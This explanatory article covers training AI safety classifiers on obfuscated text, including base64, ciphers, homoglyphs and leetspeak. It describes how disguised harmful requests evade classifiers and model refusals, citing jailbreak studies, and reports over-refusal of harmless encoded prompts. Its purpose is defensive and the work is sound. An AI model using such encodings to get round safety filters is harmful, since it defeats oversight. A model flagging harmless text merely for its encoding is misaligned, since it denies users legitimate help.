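# Training safeguard classifiers on encoded and obfuscated text

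## What is a safeguard classifier, and why does disguised text cause it trouble?

A safeguard classifier is a model that labels each text entering or leaving an AI system as harmful or harmless, so that the operator can block harmful text or send it for review. It is separate from the assistant that answers the user, which is called the guarded model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) gives OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, an openly available classifier, as typical examples. Many of these classifiers are language models that a developer has trained further on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text.

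Most of those examples are in ordinary writing, but people also paste in code, encoded strings and text full of odd characters. Some rewrite a request so that a filter will not recognise it. Developers have responded by rewriting known harmful requests in the same ways and training their classifiers on the results.

### Where the classifiers sit, and the two errors they make

An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic combines the two. The input classifier reads the whole input, wrapped in a template that describes the task. As the model writes its reply, the output classifier estimates at each step whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once that estimate passes a threshold. The output classifier evaluates the reply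 itself, however the request was worded. The input classifier is meant to catch attempts to get around the output classifier, for instance by asking for an encoded reply.

Any classifier of this kind makes two errors. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Suppose that 10,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are harmful (the numbers are invented):

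| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The FNR is 10 in 100, or 10%, and the FPR is 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Even so, more than half of the 189 flagged messages are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common. Lowering the flagging threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Measured false alarm figures vary widely with the texts tested. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though some of those refusals may have been deserved. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, ran the open classifier WildGuard on 100 harmless prompts in plain English, and it blocked 45. Those prompts came from a test set that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so they are much harder than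 everyday traffic, and the two figures are not directly comparable. Deployed systems still raise false alarms and miss harmful text, and Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* warns users to expect both.

### What a disguise does to the text

Language models, including classifiers, process text as tokens rather than letter by letter. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and passes the model a sequence of numbers that represent them. A common word usually gets its own token, while an unusual string is split into fragments of one, two or three characters.

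The table shows one harmless sentence in three forms. The cuts are only indicative, since every model family has its own tokeniser.

| Form | Text | A likely division into tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Water the fern on Friday. | Water · the · fern · on · Friday · . |
| Digits for letters | W4t3r th3 f3rn 0n Fr1d4y. | W · 4 · t · 3 · r · th · 3 · f · 3 · rn · 0 · n · Fr · 1 · d · 4 · y · . |
| Base64 | V2F0ZXIgdGhlIGZlcm4gb24gRnJpZGF5Lg== | V · 2 · F · 0 · ZX · Ig · dG · hl · IG · Zl · cm · 4 · g · b · 24 · g · Rn · Jp · ZG · F · 5 · Lg · == |

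The digit version is easy for a person to read, but the full stop is the only original token left. Base64, a standard way of storing data as plain characters, changes the text more. It takes three characters at a time, writes them as 24 bits, splits the bits into four groups of six, and gives each group one of 64 symbols. The symbols for a letter therefore depend on its neighbours and its position, so there is no single base64 spelling of "water" for a model to learn. Adding a space before the sentence changes the first eight symbols from V2F0ZXIg to IFdhdGVy, although the words are the same.

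A transform is a fixed rule that changes how a text is written but not what it says. Transforms that work alike, such as letter-substitution ciphers, make up a transform family. Because the meaning stays the same, the correct label does too, whether the text encoded in base64 is a harmless sentence about a fern or a harmful request. But a classifier that has learned to connect certain tokens with the label "harmful" won't find them in the transformed text. It can still get the label right if it can recover the original text or has learned something else about how such texts look.

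### The reading gap

Disguised text is most dangerous when the guarded model can read it but the classifier cannot, because the classifier lets the request through and the guarded model may answer it. If both can read the text, the classifier can at least judge its content. If neither can, the request passes the check, but the guarded model cannot usefully answer a question it cannot decode. The danger therefore depends on both models, and text that looks very strange may be harmless.

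Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, a study of how the safety training of chat models fails, observed both situations in two models from the same company. They gave each model 32 harmful prompts in several base64 variants. In the "raw" variant, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear reply to every harmful prompt and also failed a harmless control prompt. The disguise had no effect on its safety because it could not use the encoding. In the same variant, GPT-4 refused 81% of the harmful prompts, complied with 16% and gave an unclear reply to 3%.

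This reassurance holds only while the guarded model stays the same. If a developer replaces it with a stronger one, or lets it run code that decodes base64 exactly, the model can become able to read disguised text that the unchanged classifier can't. The need to limit computation can also widen this gap. A classifier has to run on all traffic, so developers are under pressure to keep it small. Even with classifiers built for deployment, Sharma and colleagues report 23.7% more computation per request.

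A model may also decipher only part of a disguised text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini tried to decipher the sentence "The parties agree to settle the dispute through binding arbitration" from a cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet. Gemini got the second half right but turned the opening into "the answers judge". Partial deciphering may favour the defender somewhat, because a classifier might need only one telling phrase to raise a flag, whereas the guarded model needs most of the request to give a useful answer.

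### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues also proposed the explanation that most later work starts from. A language model is first pretrained to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, which very likely includes plenty of base64, and a large model learns to read it. Safety training comes afterwards, uses far less data, and probably contains almost nothing as unnatural as an encoded instruction. The model can therefore follow a request written in base64, but its training to refuse harmful requests doesn't carry over. They called this mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining does. They also proposed a second failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets a model's helpfulness against its caution, which doesn't require disguised text. The companies had not published their training data, so Wei and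 colleagues could support their explanation only indirectly, by showing that prompts based on it worked.

Wei and colleagues were writing about the model's own refusals. A separate classifier can fail in two ways, and the distinction matters for anyone deciding what to train on. It may be too weak to read the text at all. Wei and colleagues foresaw this and argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. The second failure is mismatched generalisation, in which the classifier can read the text but still passes it because nothing in its training connected text of that kind with the label "harmful".

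Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish between these failures in two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and WildGuard, which has 7 billion. They put 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through 19 encodings. On the genuine ciphers, neither classifier blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts. This may be because the classifiers could not read them. A classifier that only gives verdicts cannot be asked to repeat what a text says, so Zhang and colleagues tested the general-purpose models the classifiers were built on. Llama Guard's base model could decode nothing in 12 of the 19 encodings, and WildGuard's could decode nothing in 14.

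That suggests a failure to read the text, but Zhang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Their main tool was a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. The probe gave no reliable signal on the ciphers, so they list those cases as unmeasured. It did work on text with invisible zero-width characters inserted, where it found harmful content in the activations for about 8 in 100 prompts (Llama Guard) and 7 in 100 (WildGuard) that the classifier nevertheless passed. The effect is small, and the experiment cannot show that the classifier could have used the content, but it suggests that a failure to read the text does not fully explain the misses.

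The two failures call for different remedies. More labelled examples can teach a classifier to act on something it can already read. Zhang and colleagues argue that further training on verdicts cannot help when the classifier's activations don't contain the information it needs. That seems right for a classifier as it stands, but training on enough base64 might also teach it to read base64, which their experiment did not test. Classifiers of similar size also differ in which disguises they miss. On fullwidth text, which uses the wide versions of Latin letters found in East Asian typography, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of the 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none.

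Mismatched generalisation has held up well as a description. Giarrusso and colleagues use it to explain the whole encoding and obfuscation branch of their taxonomy, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it with the hypothesis that techniques which fail individually may succeed in combination. The idea's premise, that safety data contains no encoded text, was reasonable in 2023 but is less so now. Sharma and colleagues add altered copies of their training examples, a practice called augmentation, and train the input classifier to block messages that try to set up coded communication.

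### What current models make of non-standard text

The strongest models can read far more encoded text than GPT-4 could. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, tested models on encoding and decoding 1,700 strings without tools or written-out reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 65.8%. Many of the strings were random characters, such as imitation passwords and keys, which a model cannot guess from context, so these scores probably understate how well the models read encoded English sentences. Models with about 8 billion parameters, the size of Llama Guard 3, were close to useless on the benchmark except on some common words.

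*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in Claude models. It tested them on questions altered in 28 ways, most of them involving ciphers. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost 7.7%.

Wei and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, but that GPT-5 might. In April 2026 the programmer Al Sweigart sent several chatbots a ROT13 message asking them to call him Christopher. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro all did so. With Opus 4.6, a safety filter paused the chat, which was clearly a false positive. Sweigart tried only one message, once per model, but the pause is consistent with Anthropic's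 *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, which tells users that base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and similar content can trigger the classifiers.

Small models behave very differently, and the most detailed recent evidence on them comes from Maddula (2026), *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*. Maddula started with 300 harmful requests in plain English, split evenly across six risk categories. A rule-based program turned each request into six variants, for a total of 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters responded to every prompt.

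The study sorts the 10,500 replies into four outcomes. Harmful compliance means that the model understood the request and gave practical help. A safe response means that the model understood the request but gave no practical help. Comprehension failure means that the reply shows the model did not understand the request, for instance by answering a different question. Empty or garbled replies count as indeterminate. A short rule identified the briefest refusals, and a much larger language model labelled nearly all the other replies. The table gives percentages across all five models and omits indeterminate replies, which never exceed 1.3%.

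| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Emoji added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Homoglyphs (lookalike Cyrillic letters) | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Digits for letters | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Digits, homoglyphs and emoji together | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 |
| Base64 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

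If a test counted only harmful replies, base64 would appear to make these models almost perfectly safe. Maddula could check this because each variant can be traced to a known seed prompt. The plain-text prompts produced 343 harmful replies. When the same models received the same requests in base64, 299 of those cases became comprehension failures, 34 became safe responses and 10 were indeterminate. In one case, Mistral 7B's output stated that it had decoded a request for ransomware, then gave the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

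The totals need caution because results varied widely between models. Mistral 7B produced 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful replies in the study, whereas Gemma 2 9B gave a safe response to 83% of the base64 prompts. Most variants also added emoji or a question frame, so the results can't be attributed to any single change. Maddula ran no harmless prompts for comparison, and all the recorded model versions were compressed to 4-bit precision, which may have made them worse at reading the prompts. The count of comprehension failures may also be somewhat too high, because a human annotator who checked 29 of them in the base64, digit and combined variants agreed with 19.

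Even so, the results are directly relevant to classifiers, because developers build classifiers from models of this size. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Llama Guard 3, misunderstood 27% of Maddula's base64 prompts and 37% of those that replaced letters with digits. Mistral 7B, from the family that Zhang and colleagues used to gauge how well WildGuard reads disguised text, misunderstood 97% and 84%. Such a failure gives a chatbot some rough protection, but in a classifier that screens prompts for a much stronger model, it is likely to produce a false negative.

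A developer can respond by adding base64 and digit swaps to the training data and, in some cases, by having a program first convert the text back to a standard form, which is called normalisation. Neither method can cover every transform in advance, because people can easily invent new ones and combine existing ones. The value of the approach therefore depends on whether training a classifier on some disguises protects it against others.

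## How are obfuscated training examples made?

A short program can make obfuscated training examples in bulk. It takes a seed, which is a plain-text example that already has a label, rewrites it with one or more transforms, and stores the result as a new example with the same label. The rewriting takes almost no compute, so one seed can yield thousands of copies. It is harder to make sure that each copy still contains what its label describes.

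### The families of transforms

Anyone building such a data set needs to know whether a transform is reversible, whether it needs a key, and whether a person can still read the result. A transform is reversible if a program can recover the original text exactly. It needs a key if undoing it takes information beyond the rule itself, such as how many places a cipher moves each letter. If a person can still read the result, a reviewer can check it by eye.

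| Family | The fern sentence, transformed | Reversible? | Key? | Readable by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character noise | `wAtEr tHe fErN oN fRiDaY.` | Often only roughly | No | Yes, if the noise is light |
| Homoglyphs and invisible characters | `Wаter thе fern on Friday.` (the a in "Water" and the e in "the" are Cyrillic) | Usually | No | Yes, and it looks unchanged |
| Encodings | `57 61 74 65 72` ("Water" in hexadecimal) | Yes | No | No, except for most URL encoding |
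| Ciphers | `Jngre gur srea ba Sevqnl.` (ROT13) | Yes, with the key | Usually | Not without working it out |
| Transliteration and mixed scripts | `Polei paporotnik v pyatnitsu.` (the Russian sentence in Latin letters) | Often only roughly | No | Yes, for someone who knows the language |
| Formatting wrappers | `{"task": "Water the fern on Friday."}` | Yes | No | Yes |

Character noise covers random capitals, stray spaces, inserted symbols and digits in place of letters. People can read it well, but a program can't always undo it. A rule that turns every 3 back into an e will also turn "3 ferns" into "e ferns". Replacing letters with random symbols discards the originals, so readability depends on how many letters the program replaces. With three of 20 letters replaced, `W#ter th@ fern on Fr%day.` is still easy to read, but with 15 replaced, `#%t@r @#% f$@# %n @r#$%@.` is unreadable.

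A lookup table can reverse most homoglyph swaps, and a program can delete invisible characters. Both methods make errors on text that uses these characters legitimately. For example, a Russian sentence may include an English product name, and Persian spelling and some emoji rely on zero-width characters.

Anyone can reverse an encoding exactly. Base64 makes a text about a third longer, and hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two symbols, doubles its length. URL encoding, which web addresses use, normally replaces only spaces and special characters, so most people can still read the fern sentence when it becomes `Water%20the%20fern%20on%20Friday.`

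Ciphers differ mainly in how many keys they have. A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places, so it has only 25 useful keys. ROT13 is the Caesar cipher that moves letters 13 places. A cipher that shuffles the alphabet freely has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Reversed text and keyboard-layout swaps can be grouped with ciphers, though they have no key to choose once the rule is fixed. A layout swap produces what someone would type with the wrong keyboard layout switched on. With a Russian layout, the fern sentence becomes `Цфеук еру аукт щт Акшвфню`, and the full stop becomes the letter `ю`.

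Transliteration spells the words of one language in the script of another, by sound. Russian has several transliteration conventions, and the "ts" in "pyatnitsu" could stand for one Russian letter or two, so a program cannot always restore the original spelling. Mixed-script text switches alphabets within a message or a single word.

Formatting wrappers put the text, unchanged, inside a structure such as a JSON object, a code block or a table. They are the mildest family of obfuscations, but they still change the tokens around the text and make an ordinary request look like data.

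Besides these fixed rules, developers use language models to translate or paraphrase a request, or to rewrite it as role-play. The model may change the request's meaning, and the original label may then no longer fit.

### From seed to training example

The pipeline below is a simplified version, but its steps are the ones any such program needs.

```
seeds  = remove_duplicates(checked_plain_examples)
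corpus = copy(seeds)

for seed in seeds:
    steps = sample_transforms(seed)      # names, order, parameters
    text  = seed.text
    for step in steps:
        text = step.apply(text)

    if text == seed.text:                      continue
    if too_long(text):                         continue
    if not recoverable(text, steps, seed.text): continue
    if text in corpus:                         continue

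    corpus.add(text, label=seed.label, seed_id=seed.id, steps=steps)

shuffle(corpus)
```

Suppose that the seed is "Water the fern on Friday.", labelled harmless, and that the program draws ROT13 followed by base64.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Seed | `Water the fern on Friday.` |
| After ROT13 | `Jngre gur srea ba Sevqnl.` |
| After base64 | `Sm5ncmUgZ3VyIHNyZWEgYmEgU2V2cW5sLg==` |

The program then reverses the two steps, base64 first, and compares the result with the seed. They match, so it stores the last line as a harmless example, with the seed's identifier and the steps it took.

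Seeds can come from existing data or from a language model. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small classifier for Russian and English, trained mostly on data from existing data sets. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a technical report on two open classifiers from the company Astroware AI. The developers wrote a safety policy with 2,940 subcategories and had language models generate prompts for each. Both teams transform harmless seeds as well as harmful ones.

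The transform has to suit the script. For translated prompts, HaloGuard's program draws from 20 transforms that work in any script and 11 that work only on Latin letters, such as casing changes and character ciphers. Chinese has no capital letters, so a casing change would leave a Chinese sentence untouched and add a duplicate to the corpus that is wrongly recorded as obfuscated. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a check against this, which corresponds to the first test in the pseudocode.

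Each transform also has to follow the same rule every time. Oblakov and colleagues used one keyboard-layout table for training and another for testing. The tables differed on a few Cyrillic letters, which the training table turned into punctuation. The test data therefore contained substitutions the classifier had never seen, even though the transform had the same name in both sets. The classifier missed fewer examples of that transform after the team aligned the tables and rebalanced the data, though the builds differed in other ways too. Storing the exact parameters with each example makes such a mismatch much easier to find.

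### When a label can pass from seed to copy

Oblakov and colleagues store the source of each obfuscated example and give the example its source's label, so nobody has to read the obfuscated copies to label them. This label inheritance is sound as long as the policy concerns only what a text says and the transform preserves that content.

Some policies also apply to the form of a message. As described above, Anthropic trains its input classifier to block messages that try to set up coded communication. A message that proposes a code has to be labelled for that proposal, even if any text encoded so far is harmless. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's built-in instructions list "leet/base64 hiding request" among the attacks that make a message unsafe, but its training data includes harmless text in leetspeak (digits for letters) with the label "safe". The two are consistent if "hiding" means hiding something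 harmful, but the instructions don't define the word, so the model has to interpret it.

Obfuscation can also destroy the original text. If a program replaces 15 of 20 letters in a harmful request, the copy keeps the label "harmful" but contains only noise. A classifier trained on many such copies would learn to treat noise as harmful, which would likely cause false positives. The recoverability check is meant to remove these copies.

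The program can easily check encodings and ciphers by reversing its own steps and comparing the result with the original text. For random capitals, it can ignore case in the comparison. If the obfuscation permanently removes letters, an exact comparison will always fail, so the developer has to set a limit on how much noise to allow or test whether a reader can still understand the message.

When Sharma and colleagues built their test set, they used a model to check that altered requests could still be understood. They gave each original request and its altered version to a version of Claude that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, and compared the two answers. If the answers did not overlap enough, they dropped the altered request. This kind of check measures whether one model can act on the disguised text, so a developer who uses it on training data would need to rerun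 it whenever the guarded model changes.

An encoded text can also end up with the wrong label if it is too long for the training pipeline. In the example shown earlier, the fern sentence takes 6 tokens in plain form and 23 in base64. HaloGuard's training pipeline accepts at most 1,200 tokens per input, so at that ratio a plain text of little more than 300 tokens would reach the limit once encoded. If a pipeline cuts off the excess, it may remove the part that made the text harmful. It is safer to drop the encoded copy or start from a shorter seed.

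### Duplicates that a program cannot see

Removing duplicates is routine in ordinary text collections, and Oblakov and colleagues use two standard tools for it. SHA-256 finds exact duplicates by giving identical texts the same fingerprint. MinHash estimates how many short fragments two texts share, so it also catches texts that differ by only a few words.

Comparing fingerprints or shared fragments does not reveal that a base64 string and a plain sentence have the same content, because their fingerprints differ completely and they share almost no fragments. If the program transforms two near-identical seeds before comparing them, both can therefore enter the corpus as apparently unrelated strings. The program can prevent this by comparing the seeds in plain text first, then running a simple exact comparison on the finished copies.

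Oblakov and colleagues scanned for overlap between their training data and their tests, but they warn that this scan also cannot detect overlap hidden by the transforms. A seed identifier on every row solves part of this problem, because a developer can then keep all the copies of one seed on the same side of the split between training and test data.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

The order of two transforms usually affects the output. Applying base64 first and ROT13 second turns the fern sentence into `I2S0MKVtqTuyVTMypz4to24tEaWcMTS5Yt==`, which shares almost nothing with the string produced by the opposite order. A program can recover the sentence from either string by undoing the steps in reverse order.

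Some orders of transforms destroy the text. Random capitalization can be applied before base64, which preserves it, but not after, because base64 treats upper and lower case as different symbols. The encoded fern sentence begins with `V2F0`, which stands for "Wat". Changed to `v2f0`, it decodes to bytes that are not valid text. Hexadecimal would survive random capitalization because it ignores case. A pipeline that combines transforms at random will regularly produce failures like this, and the recoverability check has to catch them.

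HaloGuard uses 31 transforms on translated prompts, which gives 930 ordered pairs of different transforms and 26,970 ordered triples. Many of these would be redundant or would fail the checks, but the count also treats each transform as a single rule, when one transform can produce many versions of the same text. Random capitals alone allow 1,048,576 versions of the fern sentence, because each of its 20 letters can be a capital or not.

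HaloGuard's developers also combine transforms with what they call attack patterns, which are reformulations by a language model, such as role-play or a claim to be authorised. More than 60 patterns are available for training. Covering every combination of 60 patterns, 31 transforms and 2,940 subcategories once would require about 5.5 million records. Their source pool contains 25,558 records with both a pattern and a transform, which would cover less than 0.5% of the combinations even if none were repeated.

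Since no developer can fill the whole grid, a practical alternative is to spread a limited number of examples widely across it. For translated text, HaloGuard's program applies one transform to each record, trying the transforms in shuffled order so that the same few don't dominate. It also caps the number of examples each transform can contribute in each language.

### Three documented recipes

The best-known recipe, which is also the least specific, comes from Sharma and colleagues. In early 2025, they described expanding their training data with translation, paraphrasing by a language model, variations in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), known jailbreaking techniques, and combinations of these. They named no individual cipher or encoding, and said they left out some details to protect the system.

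The test attacks in the paper included ciphers, translation and rewording, and some of these alterations overlapped with those used in training. The paper's list of contributions credits two team members with a library of transformations for both training and testing. Ciphers were therefore probably among the training transformations, but this evidence doesn't show which ones or in what proportion. In an experiment with a quarter of the training data, using more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers better at catching attacks.

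HaloGuard adopts Anthropic's general approach of writing a policy and generating training data from it, but documents the transforms in much more detail. Its source pool includes 210,396 records with a deterministic transform, one that always gives the same output for the same input and settings. The stated aim is to cover common disguises in the training data, not to teach "arbitrary decoding".

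That figure describes the pool from which the developers assembled the final corpus of 1,259,451 records. The pool's categories overlap, so a record with both an attack pattern and a transform may appear in several counts. The exported corpus also no longer tags each record with its transform. Dividing the figure by the corpus size would therefore not give the share of disguised text that the classifier saw.

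Of the 464,092 rows in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data, 38,729 (8.3%) are obfuscated copies that the team added using eight transforms. Including text that was already transformed in the source data sets brings the total to 47,421 rows, or about 10%. The team mixed the obfuscated rows with ordinary ones throughout training rather than using them in a separate stage.

Sorting both lists by family shows how little the two recipes have in common. The numbers in the last column are training rows.

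| Family | *HaloGuard 1.0* | Oblakov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise | Spacing, punctuation, casing, leetspeak | Inserted symbols (6,474), replaced symbols (6,299), random case (6,163), respelling by sound (3,410), leetspeak (2,790) |
| Homoglyphs and invisible characters | Homoglyphs and other Unicode substitutions | Zero-width characters (6,479) |
| Encodings | Base64, hexadecimal, URL | None |
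| Ciphers | ROT-style ciphers, reversed text | Keyboard-layout swap (3,548) |
| Transliteration and mixed scripts | None listed | Russian in Latin letters (3,566) |
| Formatting wrappers | JSON, XML, markdown, code block, table | None |

Nearly two thirds of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's obfuscated rows are character noise, and the rest mostly reflect how Russian speakers type. That is reasonable for a classifier meant for Russian traffic, but it also means that "trained on obfuscated text" has quite different meanings in these two reports. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's instructions mention base64, but none of its eight transforms produces any. Any ability it has to handle base64 must come from its base model, the attack templates in its training data or examples that happened to be in the source data sets.

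HaloGuard has the broader list of transforms, and its wrappers and encodings match material that developers and office workers paste into chatbots every day. But the list's breadth is little evidence of how well the classifier learned each transform. The report doesn't break down the 210,396 records by transform, so base64 might account for a large or very small share of them.

### Labels that an automatic judge cannot check

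Large synthetic corpora need automatic quality control. HaloGuard's pipeline includes a judge, a language model that compares each record with the written policy and rewrites prompts that have deviated from it. *HaloGuard 1.0* states that the judge skips batches containing encoded text because it cannot decode that text.

Skipping these batches is better than letting the judge guess. A model that cannot read a record has no basis for approving it, and would damage it by attempting repairs, since changing a single base64 symbol can garble the text. But skipping leaves any mistakes in place. For example, a language model asked to write a harmful prompt might reply "I can't help with that." If the program encodes this reply in base64 and files it as harmful, a filter that looks for refusals will no longer recognise it, and the classifier will receive a harmless sentence labelled "harmful".

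HaloGuard's developers ran into the same problem with ordinary languages. When a translation model refused in Swahili, their filter missed the refusal because it looked for English phrases. They replaced the filter with a multilingual model that compares the meaning of a text with a set of typical refusals. This works for Swahili because the model has learned some of the language, so it would help with base64 only if the model could read that too.

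Their check on whether translations kept the meaning of harmful prompts made the opposite error. In a trial with Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other tests and a manual review had found accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. An automatic judge that cannot read the text it is checking may approve bad records or reject good ones, and its verdicts alone do not show which error it is making.

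With fixed transforms, the developer starts with the plain text, so all checks that depend on meaning should run before the transform, while the judge can still read the example. After that, the program needs only mechanical checks, such as whether the text changed and whether it can recover the original. HaloGuard's pipeline applies its fixed transforms after generating the prompts, so it can follow this order.

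Later corrections have to follow the same order. If a judge rewrites or relabels a seed after the program has made copies, the copies keep the old text and label. The developer then has to delete them and make new ones, which is easy if each row has a seed identifier but close to impossible otherwise.

Checking early still depends on the labels being right. Oblakov and colleagues took their labels from the source data sets and did not have people relabel the examples, so they have no figure of their own for how often people would agree. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with the labels of public English benchmarks, and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 731 of them. They judged this by their own policy, so some of those cases may be differences of policy, and disputed cases are bound to contain more errors than a random sample. But public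 data sets of this kind are used as seeds as well as tests, so their labeling errors can carry over into the obfuscated training examples.

Augmentation repeats any labelling error in the seed examples. A wrongly labelled seed with ten disguised copies gives the classifier eleven wrong examples. If every seed has ten copies, the overall error rate stays the same, but the errors now come in clusters that train the classifier to make the same mistake. A reviewer may be unable to read the ten disguised copies, so checking the plain seeds is a much better use of a reviewer's time than checking the finished corpus.

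## Why must harmless text be transformed as well?

If a developer encodes only the harmful seeds, every base64 example in the training data is labelled "harmful". The classifier can then get all of these examples right without decoding them. It only has to flag anything that looks like base64, which is easy to recognise from its long unbroken runs of letters and digits.

A pattern like this is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. A classifier that has learned it will flag `V2F0ZXIgdGhlIGZlcm4gb24gRnJpZGF5Lg==`, the fern sentence in base64, as readily as a harmful request. Small classifiers are especially likely to learn it, since many can't decode base64 and have little other information to use.

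### What it costs to flag every encoded message

Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 10,000 base64 messages a day and 50 of them are harmful. A classifier that flags every base64 message catches all 50 but also raises 9,950 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. At one minute per message, a reviewer would need about 167 hours to check one day's flags.

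The table compares this classifier with two others that can read some of the text.

| Classifier | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all base64 | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| FPR 10%, FNR 10% | 45 | 995 | 4.3% |
| FPR 1%, FNR 10% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

If *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, then

precision = *p*(1 − FNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR].

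When *p* is very small, the false positive rate largely determines the result. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) makes the same point about internet censors who search for rare traffic.

### Why a test on harmful text alone misses the problem

A classifier that flags all base64 gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful base64 requests. The error shows up only when the test also includes harmless text encoded in base64.

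*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study measured the models' own refusals rather than a separate classifier's verdicts, but the same measurement problem applies to both. Each model received 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on matching themes, first in plain text and then with homoglyphs. The homoglyph prompts also included a template that announced the encoding and asked the model to work with it. The table shows how many prompts out of 100 each model refused.

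| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Homoglyphs, harmful | Homoglyphs, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused harmful homoglyph prompts most often, but it refused harmless ones just as often, so its refusals gave no information about whether a request was harmful. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful prompts but kept most of its ability to distinguish them from harmless ones. A test using only harmful prompts would still rank Llama first.

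The result depends on the disguise as well as the model. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used Unicode's bold mathematical letters instead, Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless prompts. They also read 11 papers on attacks that transform the input and two widely used benchmarks for excessive refusal. The attack papers concentrate on harmful text, and the benchmarks don't mention encodings or ciphers, so disguised harmless text gets little attention in either field. This gap matters for classifiers too, because a false positive rate measured on plain text doesn't show how often a classifier flags disguised harmless text.

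### Giving both labels the same disguise

The usual remedy is to transform harmless examples too. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a strict version in which each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, with much of the same sensitive vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. The developers apply the same wrappers to both prompts, so that an encoding, a code block or a role-play frame appears with both labels and predicts neither.

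Suppose the training data contains *h* harmful and *b* harmless examples of one transform. A classifier that recognises the transform but cannot read the text does best by scoring every such example *h* / (*h* + *b*). If there are no harmless examples, that score is 1. If the numbers are equal, it is 0.5, and the classifier can do better only by finding something in the text that separates the two groups.

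Harmful and harmless examples have to be balanced within each transform, not just across the whole data set. If most ROT13 examples were harmful and most base64 examples harmless, the total might look balanced while the classifier learned to treat ROT13 as harmful and base64 as harmless. Requests and replies each need the same balance. In the augmented part of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data, Oblakov and colleagues report about 0.81 harmful examples for every harmless one among requests, and 1.68 among replies. A classifier that could recognise augmented text but not read it would therefore give requests a harm score of about 45% and replies about 63%. With the 50% threshold that HiveTraceGuard-Pro uses, it would pass every augmented request and flag every augmented reply. HiveTraceGuard-Pro itself clearly does better on requests, but its developers did not test it on transformed replies.

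Harmless examples should probably also include ordinary messages that mention an encoding. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues put untransformed harmless prompts in their template, which announces an encoding, Llama's refusals rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%. A classifier could similarly learn to associate phrases such as "decode this string" with harm unless its training data also includes them in harmless requests.

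The choice of harmless seeds also matters. HaloGuard's developers use separate harmless data for false alarms on prompts that come close to a forbidden topic and for false alarms on everyday prompts, which can result from unusual formatting, for instance. If developers transformed only the sensitive harmless prompts, the training data would contain no encoded shopping lists or disguised homework questions. Even a broad set of encoded prompts leaves out file data such as images, certificates and keys, which is also commonly encoded in base64. This data contains no sentence to judge, so a developer would have to add real examples of it.

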